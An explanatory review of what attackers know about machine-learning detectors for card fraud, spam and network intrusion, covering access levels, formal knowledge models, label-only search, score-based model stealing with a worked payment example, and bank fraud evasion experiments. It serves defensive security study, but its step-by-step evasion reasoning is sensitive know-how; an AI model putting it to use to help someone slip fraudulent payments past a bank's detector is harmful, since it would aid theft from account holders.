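# What attackers know about machine-learning detectors: white-box, grey-box and black-box access

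## What an attacker can know about a detector and how they find out

Banks, email providers and security companies use machine-learning detectors to find the few malicious items among the payments, messages, files and network connections they handle. A detector consists of a step that turns an input into numbers, a trained model, and a threshold that turns the model's output into a label, malicious or legitimate. Evasion means changing a malicious input so that a trained detector labels it legitimate. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the academic study of such attacks to 2004, when work on spam filters showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a simple filter and leave the message readable.

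An attacker needs to know something about the detector to choose the changes well. They may have a complete copy of it, know roughly which data go into it, or know only that the bank probably has one.

### One payment on its way through a detector

The raw input is a payment's amount, merchant, country, time and card number. Feature extraction turns these into the list of numbers that the model receives, some of which come from earlier payments on the same card or at the same shop terminal. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) described each of more than 30 million real transactions with 30 features and added 13 aggregates, such as the total spent on the card in the same country over the past 24 hours. The aggregates raised the score of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, from 0.163 to 0.219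 on a measure of detection quality where 1 is perfect.

An attacker may well learn how a bank computes its features without learning the history of a particular card, or the reverse. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) bases its model of a card thief on this distinction. The thief chooses the payment amount, knows some fixed facts about the card and may know how the bank computes its features, but does not know the values of the aggregates, because those depend on payments the thief never saw.

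The model then produces a score. In the system that *ARMS* (2020) describes, the score lies between 0 and 1 and usually stands for the probability of fraud. The algorithm, its trained parameters and the score can all leak at this stage. Some mail systems disclose their scores by design. Microsoft 365 writes the results of its spam and malware scans into the headers of incoming messages, according to Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations*. In Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, one header holds a rating of how likely the message is to be spam, according to Microsoft's *Examine message headers and spam confidence levels*.

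The next thing an attacker can know is the threshold. In *ARMS*, a set of rules takes the score and the features and returns one of three actions: accept, alert or decline. Operators can switch rules on and off at any time. Cut-off values and rules can leak separately from the model. When the payment company Stripe blocks a payment, the record it shows merchants, as described in *Transaction risk prevention*, contains a risk level, a numeric score on certain plans, and a message that Stripe blocked the charge as too risky.

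Someone trying to make a payment can see that it was blocked but not that it raised an alert, and most detection happens after the payment has gone through. Nguyen and colleagues put the limit for the real-time check at about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for simple rules and models that work mostly on raw features. A slower second stage uses the card's history and sends alerts to investigators. In their data, investigators had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. A thief whose payment succeeds therefore learns little at first, since the payment may have passed for good or may be waiting for review.

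Human review can also leak information. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process in which the bank first asks the customer, specialists investigate if the customer does not answer, and alerts that the specialists have no time for go to a backlog or disappear. Anyone who can read the case files could learn which kinds of payment go unchecked. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), investigators' findings usually return to the detector as new rules or retraining data. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses one classifier for investigators' recent verdicts and another for labels that arrive late. The training data and its labels can leak during this feedback step, and outsiders can also influence them.

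Other detectors reveal less to an attacker. A network intrusion detector typically sends its alerts to an administrator's console, where the intruder cannot see them. On Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of checks (on automation, the account, its activity and the content), and a blocked spammer cannot tell which layer blocked them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the Facebook case and calls such systems "invisible" because ordinary users may not know whether anything happened, when, or why.

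### Three levels of access

With white-box access, the attacker knows the detector's features, algorithm and trained parameters, and usually its training data. With grey-box access, the attacker knows only some of these, for example the features but not the parameters. With black-box access, the attacker knows nothing about the internals but may still be able to send inputs and observe the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the same three terms in its taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) and explains that researchers study white-box attacks, despite how much knowledge they assume, to test a system against the worst case.

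Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. NIST puts an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data in the grey-box group, while many papers would call that attacker white-box. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found that one team's "white-box" attacker was nearly identical to another team's "gray-box" attacker. They want researchers to drop the box terms and state, for every component of the system, what the attacker knows and whether the attacker can read it or write to it. The terms are probably too common to drop, but stating the attacker's knowledge and access takes one sentence and removes most of the confusion.

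An attacker with black-box access still knows something about the detector. Biggio and Roli point out that someone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for, and therefore roughly what data its makers trained it on, and needs some idea of which changes could affect its output. If the detector judges programs by their behaviour when they run, adding code that never runs will have no effect.

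How much a black-box attacker can learn depends mostly on queries, which are inputs sent to the detector to see how it responds, and on feedback, which is what the attacker sees afterwards: a score, a label, an indirect sign such as a blocked payment, or nothing. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by query access and feedback. They separate attackers who can query interactively from those who cannot, such as a malware author who has no way to try a file on the victim's system first. For feedback, they distinguish the label alone, the scores of the few likeliest labels, and all the scores. The last two cases are the same for a detector with only two labels, because the probability of "legitimate" is one minus the probability of "malicious".

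Querying a detector can also be risky or difficult. Lunghi and colleagues stress that every query in card fraud is a real attempted fraud, and the thief can lose the card if it fails. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) identify three ways to observe a network detector's output directly: the attacker can check which traffic arrives if the detector automatically stops bad traffic, get into the console or the logs, or buy the same product and try it at home. They consider all three difficult, and each extra query raises the chance that another defence will detect the attacker.

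### Reading is not writing

The three levels describe what an attacker knows about a detector, not whether they can change it. NIST lists the attacker's capabilities separately, including control over the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs at the time of use.

Evasion requires only control over the input. Poisoning means changing the training data or labels so that the detector learns the wrong rule. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted before deployment, that makes the detector pass inputs carrying a chosen trigger. To exploit one, the attacker must plant it during training and later put the trigger into the malicious input. Control over the source code is also enough to plant a backdoor, which NIST considers a particular concern when an organisation outsources training.

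An attacker may be able to read a detector's training data without being able to change it, or change it without being able to read it. An intruder who copies the training set can train a similar detector at home without altering the original. An intruder inside a company network can produce traffic that may end up in the next round of training. According to Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, producing this traffic does not reveal which features the detector uses, and an intruder who cannot see the training set cannot even confirm that the traffic was added. Reading the training set may not reveal the features either, because a company may store raw packet captures and compute the features only just before training.

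Some papers conflate an attacker's knowledge of a model with the ability to manipulate its training. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) defines the white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and can use access to the data or model to manipulate training. A defender using that definition might restrict access to the parameters and believe this prevents poisoning, while mislabelled payments still enter the training data through routine retraining.

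Write access can also be limited and routine. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains that merchants can use their own accounts to change the default threshold for blocking payments. Anyone with a merchant's login can read and change that setting for that merchant without learning any of the model's parameters.

### Routes to knowledge

The entries below describe usual cases, based on where the parts of a detector are normally located. The last column covers only the attacker's knowledge.

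| Route | Parts revealed | Resulting access level |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customer's stolen login | That customer's payment history; whether a payment goes through | Black-box, with a few queries and indirect feedback |
| Merchant's stolen login | Risk levels and sometimes scores for that merchant's payments; the merchant's own threshold | Grey-box at most: the threshold but not the model |
| Administrator's stolen login | Alerts, logs, rules, thresholds | Grey-box; the model may stay closed |
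| Engineer's stolen login | Anything from one piece of feature code to the features, parameters and training data together | Grey-box to white-box |
| Malware on a customer's device | Past payments and new ones as the customer makes them | Black-box, with better knowledge of one customer |
| Malware on the detector's host | Model and feature code if the intruder can read them; otherwise inputs and outputs | White-box, or black-box with full feedback |
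| Employee | Whatever the job requires: case files for an investigator, nearly everything for a model developer | Any of the three |
| Data supplier | The supplied share of the training data, perhaps with labels | Grey-box |
| Model supplier | Architecture and parameters as delivered; often not the client's thresholds or later retraining | White-box at delivery, grey-box afterwards |
| Purchased copy of the product | Labels or scores for as many inputs as the buyer likes | Black-box with many queries |
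| Published weights | Architecture and parameters, often the features | White-box if the operator runs the model unchanged, otherwise grey-box |

How an attacker gets in does not determine how much they learn about the detector. At a bank, for example, a customer's stolen password opens one account history, while an engineer's may open the model store. Much also depends on who built the detector. A company that develops its own holds the parameters, the feature list and the training data somewhere on its network. A company that buys one often has none of these, as Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues observe, and receives only alerts. In that case, even the most senior administrator's login cannot yield the parameters, because the vendor never handed them over. The vendor becomes the better target because a break-in there could expose every client that uses the product, though Apruzzese and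 colleagues consider one unlikely.

Attackers who use malware also vary in how much they learn. An intruder on the machine that runs a commercial detector may find compiled code that reveals little, and the readable source code of an in-house system may be on another computer. Suya and colleagues mention a model that runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, where the attacker can send unlimited queries but cannot read the parameters. Malware on a customer's device gives the attacker the card history that a thief with a cloned card lacks. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that this scales, because the attacker has to infect each victim separately. Features computed from the shop terminal's history also remain hidden.

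An attacker who buys a copy of the detector can experiment on it without anyone watching, but has to find out which product the target uses and then guess how the target has configured it.

### Computing, estimating or guessing

With white-box access, an attacker can compute an evasive input. They search the permitted versions of a malicious input for the one with the lowest score, usually while keeping it close to the original. If the model is a neural network, its gradient shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature, so the attacker can use it to choose changes that lower the score. Gradient methods work less well on decision trees, which are common in fraud detection, but an attacker with a full copy of the model can still test candidates on it. The bank sees no failed attempts, because the attacker makes them all on their own copy.

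An attacker who doesn't have the detector's parameters has to estimate how it responds to different inputs. If queries return scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input to see roughly which way the score falls. If queries return only labels, the attacker can use repeated queries to trace the boundary between inputs that pass and inputs that do not. The attacker can also train a surrogate, a model that imitates the detector, and compute an evasive input against it. This relies on transfer, which occurs when an input crafted against one model also succeeds against another. The method suits a grey-box attacker who knows the features and can collect similar data. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes a malware-evasion competition in which several of the defenders' models used a public feature set called Ember. Attackers tested changes on their own Ember models before checking them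 against the real target. Lunghi and colleagues consider the method harder to apply to card fraud because labelled fraud data are difficult to get.

An attacker who can't query the detector and has no suitable data has to guess from general knowledge of the field. For network intrusion, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues judge a similar case to be the most realistic, in which the attacker knows some of the features but gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. Their judgement is based on feasibility, not on a count of incidents.

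Even a computed answer may be of limited use, because the attacker computes it in feature space (the numbers the model receives) but has to act in problem space (the real file, payment or traffic). An attacker can easily raise the "duration" of a network connection in a spreadsheet, but doing it in practice means rewriting the malware so that it communicates more slowly and still works. A card thief with a perfect copy of the bank's model would still need the stolen card's history to calculate its score. The copy would also become outdated, because banks retrain their models as spending and fraud change.

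## Formal models of attacker knowledge, with a worked example

Researchers model what an attacker knows in several ways, which are easier to compare using a small made-up detector. The detector flags a payment if 0.5a + 2p + 0.8c is at least 5, where a is the amount in thousands of euros, p is 1 if the account has never paid this recipient before and 0 if it has, and c is the number of transfers from the account that day, including the current one. A real bank would use many more features and probably not a simple weighted sum, but three features are enough to show how much each kind of knowledge would help a thief who has broken into an account and wants to send as much money as possible to a new recipient.

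### The knowledge tuple

Biggio and Roli write an attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and the objective it minimises during training, and w the trained parameters. In the example, D is the bank's record of past payments and which were fraud. X contains amount, new payee and transfers that day. The algorithm f compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, and w holds the weights 0.5, 2 and 0.8 and the cut-off of 5.

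A perfect-knowledge attacker knows all four parts exactly, so θ = (D, X, f, w). Tests against this white-box attacker give an upper bound on the damage an attack can do.

A limited-knowledge attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the training data or the parameters. They collect similar data and train a surrogate on it to estimate the parameters. Their knowledge is then (D̂, X, f, ŵ), where a hat marks an estimate. If they don't know the algorithm either, they pick a plausible one, and their knowledge is (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). Biggio and Roli group this second attacker with one who knows the algorithm but finds attacks on it too hard to compute, since both have to work on a substitute.

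For the zero-knowledge attacker, every part has a hat, giving (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ). No part is blank, since even this attacker can make rough guesses.

A hat marks something as an estimate but doesn't show how good the estimate is. An input that works on the attacker's surrogate still has to transfer to the real detector. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019) identifies the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main influences on transfer. The tuple also describes white-box knowledge incompletely. It has no term for a customer's payment history, which some work on bank fraud adds. Even an attacker who knows w may be unable to find a well-hidden backdoor in it.

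### Partial features, feedback and control over the input

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) reports that security companies tend to keep their features secret rather than their algorithms. A commercial malware detector might have a published architecture and use both features that anyone can work out, such as the system calls a program makes, and undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score. A formal model that uses a single symbol for all the features cannot describe an attacker who knows only some of them.

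Their model, FAIL, has four dimensions:

- **Features:** the subset of features that the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** the learning algorithm that the attacker uses in place of the detector's own, which may or may not be the same. Knowledge of the parameters also falls under this dimension.
- **Instances:** the labelled training examples that the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** the subset of features that the attacker can change.

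Leverage is the main addition, since it covers what an attacker can control rather than what they know. The thief in the example may know all three features but can freely choose only the amount. The payee is new, and the transfer count is at least 1. Suciu and colleagues note that features an attacker cannot change may cancel out the effect of those they can. The new payee and the first transfer add 2.8 to the score, and the thief can compensate only by sending less.

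Suciu and colleagues used an existing attack to measure how much each dimension matters. The attack changes pixels in images of handwritten digits so that a neural network classifies one digit as another. They restricted the attacker in one way at a time and made 100 attempts in each condition.

| Restriction on the attacker | Success on own surrogate | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
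| 32% of the features missing | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of the features missing | 86% | 7% |
| Surrogate has one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Surrogate has half the neurons in its fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| Only 70% of the training data | 93% | 18% |
| Can change only 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Can change only 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Can change only 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

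The attackers who lacked information mostly did not know they were failing. With 62% of the features missing, the attack seemed to work 86 times in 100 on the surrogate but worked only 7 times in 100 on the target. With so few attempts, the difference between 3% and 7% means little, but the drop from 80% is far too large to be chance.

Earlier work had reported success rates above 80% even when the attacker's network had a different architecture. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the earlier attackers had built training sets that made their surrogates unusually similar to the target. Digit recognition is also very different from fraud detection. Missing features also hurt the attacker in the same paper's security experiment, a poisoning attack on an Android malware detector. The attack worked half the time with full knowledge and at most 12% of the time when the attacker lacked some of the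 features.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues built their model for network intrusion detectors. They assume an attacker who already controls a machine inside the network, and describe that attacker by five "powers". Power over the training data can mean reading it, writing to it or neither. Knowledge of the feature set and knowledge of the detection model can each be full, partial or absent. Feedback can be unlimited, limited or absent. The last power, manipulation depth, is whether the attacker changes the real traffic or the numbers computed from it.

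This model lists feedback separately, which is useful because attackers differ widely in how much they get. In the table of published attacks on network detectors by Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, query budgets range from tens of queries to no limit. Manipulation depth shows which attacks work only in feature space. A thief would need control of the bank's feature extraction to set c to 1 for the sixth transfer of the day. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues also rank the powers by how realistic they are, and they place such attacks among the least realistic.

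| | Biggio and Roli's tuple | FAIL | Five powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Exact or estimated | The examples the attacker has | Read, write or neither |
| Features | Exact or estimated | The subset the attacker knows | Full, partial or none |
| Algorithm and parameters | Two separate terms | One dimension | One power |
| Feedback | No term; a possible aid in building a surrogate | A limit on the attacker's budget | Its own power |
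| Control over the input | Described separately, as a capability | The subset of features the attacker can change | Real input or computed features |

None of the three models is best for every purpose. Only the tuple separates a thief who knows that the bank uses a weighted sum from one who knows the weights. For a payment detector, I would want a model with that distinction, FAIL's leverage and an explicit entry for feedback.

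### Which information an attacker can compute from other information

When two attackers know different things, it is often unclear which is better informed. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) give a test for this in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*. One source of information dominates another if an efficient program can use what the first provides to compute everything the second provides.

Parameters dominate scores, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model on any input to get its score. Scores dominate labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. No program can always recover scores from labels, because two models can give the same label to every input but different scores to one input. Scores do not in general reveal the parameters either, because infinitely many versions of a non-linear model can fit any finite number of scores. The proof makes an exception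 for linear models, because an attacker with enough scores can solve a set of equations for the parameters.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort information into four categories (the model, the data, the training procedure and the defences) and rank sources only within a category. Training data and query access belong to different categories, so the framework leaves them unranked, but it doesn't rule out that one could replace the other. An attacker with the training data and the exact training code could retrain the detector and come close to its parameters, though perhaps not match them. Suciu and colleagues found that their software processed examples in an order that varied between runs, which changed the parameters.

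"Grey-box" therefore covers many attackers who cannot all be ranked by how much they know. If an attacker either knows exactly or estimates each of the four parts of Biggio and Roli's tuple, there are 16 combinations. Knowing all four exactly is white-box, estimating all four is black-box, and the other 14 combinations are grey-box. A few make little sense, such as knowing the exact parameters of an unknown algorithm, but partial knowledge and different kinds of feedback add many other possibilities.

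Extra information can make a particular attack worse, but not the best possible attack, because the attacker can ignore the information. For example, Suciu and colleagues' poisoning attack on an image classifier would have worked slightly more often with 70% of the training data than with all of it.

To see which categories matter in practice, Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, mostly from 2022 or later, and narrowed them to 20. They compared results on two standard collections of photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Against ImageNet models with no special defences, an attack that used only labels caused errors on 99.5% of images, and one that used scores did so on 98.5%. Attacks that used the parameters reached between 95.6% and 100%. Other attackers could not query the target and trained surrogates instead. Three of these attacks, which used the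 target's training data and training procedure, reached 72%, 80% and 93%, while a fourth reached 19%.

Information about the model thus had the largest effect. Attackers who had the parameters gained little from information about the data and training, but attackers without access to the model depended on it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum complain that papers on transfer often assume knowledge of the training procedure without saying so.

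The evidence on training data is weaker than the summary suggests. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used the target's training data succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 47% for one that used unrelated images. But the two attacks had different targets, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the 47% result unreliable. The attacks in the survey also altered the images by different amounts, and the success rates don't account for the number of queries, which is a large part of the cost to a thief.

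### The example with full knowledge, estimates and trials

Suppose the thief makes the first transfer of the day to a new payee, so p = 1 and c = 1. With full knowledge, they solve 0.5a + 2.8 < 5 and find, without any trials, that any amount below €4,400 (a < 4.4) will pass.

Now suppose the thief knows the features, the form of the detector and the cut-off of 5, but has to estimate the weights from similar data. If the estimates are 0.4, 2.5 and 1.0, the thief calculates a limit of €3,750. The true score at that amount is 4.675, so the payment passes, but the thief has given up €650, or about 15% of what they could have sent.

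If the estimates are 0.4, 1.5 and 0.8, the calculated limit is 6.75. A payment of almost €6,750 has a true score of nearly 6.2, and the detector flags it. Both sets of estimates give the amount a weight of 0.4, so they differ only in the other two weights. One thief overestimates how much the new payee and the first transfer add to the score, and the other underestimates it. A thief who doesn't know the direction of the error can leave a safety margin, but here it would have to be about 35%.

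A thief who knows none of the weights can still search for the limit by trying payments, if the bank blocks flagged payments at once and the thief can see this. Suppose the thief assumes the limit is between 0 and 16. They try the midpoint, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat. The left half of the table below holds c at 1. The right half adds 1 to c with every attempt, as a detector that counts blocked transfers would.

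| Trial | Amount (c stays at 1) | Score | Result | Amount (c rises) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6.8 | Flagged | 8 | 6.8 | Flagged |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | Passes | 4 | 5.6 | Flagged |
| 3 | 6 | 5.8 | Flagged | 2 | 5.4 | Flagged |
| 4 | 5 | 5.3 | Flagged | 1 | 5.7 | Flagged |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.05 | Flagged | 0.5 | 6.25 | Flagged |
| 6 | 4.25 | 4.925 | Passes | 0.25 | 6.925 | Flagged |

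With c fixed, six trials narrow the limit to between 4.25 and 4.5. The thief now knows that €4,250 will pass, only €150 less than with full knowledge, but the detector has flagged four of the six attempts.

When c rises, the detector flags all six, and the thief wrongly concludes that the limit is below €250. Each attempt lowers the limit by 1.6, from 4.4 to 2.8 and then to 1.2, so from the fourth attempt on no amount can pass. The thief could keep c at 1 by making one attempt a day, but that gives the bank and the account holder six days to notice.

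If the bank counts only completed transfers, the €4,000 payment in the second trial would go through and raise c to 2, and the payee would no longer be new. The limit for the next payment to that payee would be €6,800, and the earlier answers would no longer apply. A thief with the formula can calculate these changes in advance, whereas one who has only labels learns about one point at a time.

### How many queries an attacker needs

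The halving search is a simple case of a problem that Lowd and Meek posed in 2005. An attacker has an ideal input that the detector flags, and wants an input that passes and is as close as possible to the ideal. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries the attacker needs to get within a chosen factor of the minimum distance if the detector returns only labels. They showed that the number grows only polynomially with the number of features for linear detectors. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes Lowd and Meek's method, in which the attacker finds a point on each side of the boundary between flagged and passing inputs, then searches along each feature in turn to estimate where the boundary runs.

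Nelson and colleagues extended the result to detectors for which either the flagged region or the passing region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear detectors and anomaly detectors that treat everything inside a sphere as normal. The attacker only has to find one input that passes and differs little from the one they originally wanted to use. They do not have to reconstruct the boundary, which for convex regions in general can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

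Suppose the flagged region is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, where the weights reflect how much the attacker minds each change. All inputs up to a given cost then form a diamond around the ideal input. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature. If the detector flags every corner, it also flags everything inside the diamond because the flagged region is convex, so the attacker has to accept a higher cost. If any corner passes, the attacker has an evasive input and can try a smaller diamond. Each round narrows the range of possible costs, as in the payment example.

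If this takes L rounds, the attacker needs at most 2D × L queries. A refined version explores one direction for several steps before checking the others, and the number of queries it needs grows with L + √L × D. Nelson and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least as many queries as the larger of D and L to guarantee success.

Suppose a detector has 43 features, the number in Nguyen and colleagues' card-fraud data. If the attacker's first bounds on the cost differ by a factor of 64, and the attacker will accept a cost 10% above the minimum, L is 6. The simple method then needs at most 516 queries, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than 43. These figures apply only to detectors that meet the theorem's conditions, and the random forest in that study might not meet them.

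In the payment example, the thief can vary only the amount, so one direction is enough. The search takes log₂(16/0.25) = 6 rounds, and no other strategy based on labels does better in the worst case. But the theorem covers only the number of queries, not how many of them raise an alarm. A thief who started at €250 and went up in steps of €250 would need 18 trials with c fixed, and the detector would flag only the last. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would want to stay hidden, but leave this out because they are studying the worst case for the defender.

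Seeing scores helps an attacker much more than a better search does. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. If the service reports the probability, the attacker can recover the weighted sum from it, so each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and offset. A model with d features has d weights and one offset, so d + 1 suitably varied queries are enough to find them all.

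The example detector has three features, so four queries suffice. Let it report the probability that corresponds to 0.5a + 2p + 0.8c − 5, and flag a payment when the probability is at least one half:

| Query | Reported probability | Recovered sum |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000, known payee, first transfer | 0.024 | −3.7 |
| €2,000, known payee, first transfer | 0.039 | −3.2 |
| €1,000, new payee, first transfer | 0.154 | −1.7 |
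| €1,000, known payee, second transfer | 0.052 | −2.9 |

Each of the last three queries differs from the top one in a single feature. Their scores differ from the top score by 0.5, 2 and 0.8, which are the weights, and subtraction then gives the offset of −5. These four queries give the attacker the whole formula without any payment being flagged, whereas the label-only search took six queries, set off four alarms and found one limit.

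The calculation needs precise probabilities. If the probabilities were rounded to two decimals, the attacker would calculate a limit of about €3,430 instead of €4,400 from the same four queries.

In experiments on logistic models with two classes, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a model trained on millions of payments is no harder to copy than one trained on a few hundred. Neural networks took more queries. Copying one with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125, and the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. Without scores, neural networks and models with several classes took up to 100 times as many queries.

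### Assumptions that deployed detectors break

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features and can query any combination of feature values. A bank's customer cannot do this, because a payee is either new or known, the transfer count follows from earlier payments, and some features depend on a history the attacker has never seen. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker submits feature values, from indirect queries, in which the attacker submits a raw input and the service computes the features. Real payments are indirect queries. All four queries in the table above could be made as payments, but an attacker who did not know that the detector counts transfers would have no reason to choose them.

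The theorems also require a detector that stays the same during the search and always gives the same answer to the same input. Retraining and rule changes break the first condition. The second condition can fail even when the model stays the same, because the first of two identical payments becomes part of the history the detector uses to assess the second payment.

The attacker must also see the result of every query. Silent network detectors and delayed fraud checks prevent this. For example, if a payment seems to pass but the bank blocks the account a day later, the attacker has already recorded the wrong label. Solving for the weights also requires a detector that discloses its scores.

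The theorems assume that the attacker wants to make few queries, but they attach no other penalty to making them. In practice, queries can also expose the attacker. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues describe a network intruder who has to spread queries over days or weeks to avoid setting off simpler alarms, but the longer campaign brings its own risk of discovery.

One assumption is that the attacker has an input that the detector passes and another that it flags. This is easy to meet, since an ordinary payment and a very large one are usually enough.

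Decision trees and random forests can divide the inputs into many separate flagged and passing regions. Neither the flagged set nor the passing set is then convex, so the guarantees of Nelson and colleagues no longer hold, though a search may still succeed. Solving equations to copy the model fails on trees because a tree's score jumps between values instead of changing smoothly. Tramèr and colleagues instead treated each distinctive confidence value as a label for one path through the tree, then varied the features one at a time to find where the path changed. On BigML, a service that hosts machine-learning models, this took 1,150 queries for a tree trained on credit data and 4,013 for one trained on survey answers.

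## Experiments on bank fraud detectors

The thief in the worked example faced a detector with three features. Banks' detectors use dozens, most of them computed from the customer's earlier payments. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested how much inside knowledge helps thieves against such detectors, using a real bank's payments and simulated thieves with four levels of knowledge.

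### The victim's payment history as a separate kind of knowledge

Carminati and colleagues added a term H, for the victim's past payments, to Biggio and Roli's tuple, giving θ = (D, X, f, w, H). H is separate because an attacker can know how the bank computes its features without knowing a particular customer's totals.

The parts of the attacker's knowledge come from different places. The study's white-box attacker might be an intern at the bank who has collected everything. Attackers usually get the payment history from the customer's side, either through a banking Trojan on the customer's device or by phishing the login and one-time password. One month of history is enough for the attack. That was a median of 11 payments among customers who made more than five a month.

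Malware and phishing also let the thief send payments from a customer's account, which the intern cannot do. A white-box theft therefore needs both a source inside the bank and a compromised customer account.

Even then, the thief controls few of the detector's inputs. The money has to go to an account the thief can empty, so the recipient is new, and the detectors have a feature that marks new recipients. In the experiments, the thief could freely choose only the amount and time of each payment. The remaining features followed from those two choices and the customer's history.

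Suppose a customer has made three payments today totalling €900. A fourth payment of €2,500 brings the day's count to 4, the total to €3,400 and the average to €850. An attack that adjusts the features directly might set the payment to €2,500 and the daily total to €1,000, a combination no real payment can produce. The thief can wait a day to reset the daily figures, but the 30-day figures will still include the earlier payments.

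Carminati and colleagues also considered an insider who avoids the limits of real payments by inserting computed features straight into the bank's system. They used three standard algorithms to alter frauds until they passed a neural network. Two of the algorithms succeeded 98% and 99% of the time, but only 16% of the altered frauds also passed a random forest trained on the same payments with the same features, so the insider's access was of little use if he had copied the wrong kind of model. The third algorithm's success rates were 12% against the neural network and 9% against the random forest.

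### Four attackers and six detectors

In the main experiment, the thief trained a surrogate detector on bank payments, generated candidate frauds, and submitted only those that the surrogate classified as legitimate. None of the attackers could query the bank's detector beforehand, and the surrogate did not learn from what the bank blocked.

| Attacker | Surrogate's training data | Features | Victim's history |
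|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Older payments from the same bank | Attacker's own choice | One month |
| Black-box with training data | The detector's training data | Attacker's own choice | Full |
| Grey-box | Older payments from the same bank | The detector's features | One month |
| White-box | None needed: an exact copy of the detector | The detector's features | Full |

"Black-box with training data" is the authors' name. Under the usual definitions this attacker has grey-box access.

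The older dataset held about 549,000 payments from 2012 and 2013, and the newer one about 471,000 from 2014 and 2015. The bank's data contained no frauds, so Carminati and colleagues worked with the bank's experts to create synthetic ones, at about 1% of payments. They trained the detectors on payments from October to January and attacked them in February. Each detector flagged the 1% of payments with the highest scores, about as many as the bank's staff could inspect. Every result is an average of ten runs.

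Four of the detectors were standard models: a random forest, a neural network, logistic regression and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Another was an active-learning system that combined an anomaly detector with a random forest trained on analysts' verdicts. BankSealer was the system the bank used.

The thieves followed three strategies: taking 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 customers, 10 payments of €10,000 from each of 160, or 5 payments of €15,000 from each of 320. Each strategy involved 1,600 frauds, but the planned totals were €4 million, €16 million and €24 million, so the amounts stolen can be compared only within a strategy.

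### Evasion rates

The second column of the table below gives the share of ordinary synthetic frauds that each detector missed in validation, before anyone tried to evade it. Each cell to its right gives the evasion rates for the 20-payment, 10-payment and 5-payment strategies, in that order.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Black-box | Black-box with training data | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
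| Random forest | 4% | 63, 60, 62% | 57, 57, 59% | 65, 52, 65% | 100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85, 89, 88% | 89, 88, 87% | 88, 85, 93% | 100% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80, 84, 87% | 76, 78, 83% | 84, 73, 93% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 100, 99, 98% | 99, 100, 98% | 100, 100, 100% | 100% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54, 71, 84% | 45, 65, 78% | 64, 78, 90% | 100% |
| BankSealer | 89% | 95, 81, 75% | 94, 82, 75% | Not tested | 100% |

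These figures use the labels in the paper's results table. The model descriptions and the discussion match those labels, but another table, which pairs surrogates with detectors, swaps the labels of XGBoost and logistic regression. However, the discussion wrongly attributes the 45% to the random forest and the 57% to active learning.

The attack clearly worked against the better detectors. The random forest missed 4% of ordinary frauds but about 60% of those from the black-box attacker. The comparison is rough because the ordinary frauds had different amounts and timings, but the gap is very large. The rates for BankSealer are much weaker evidence that the attack worked, since it missed 89% of frauds from thieves who did not try to evade it. The bank's analysts had set it to treat mainly foreign connections as suspicious, and the simulated thief used a domestic one.

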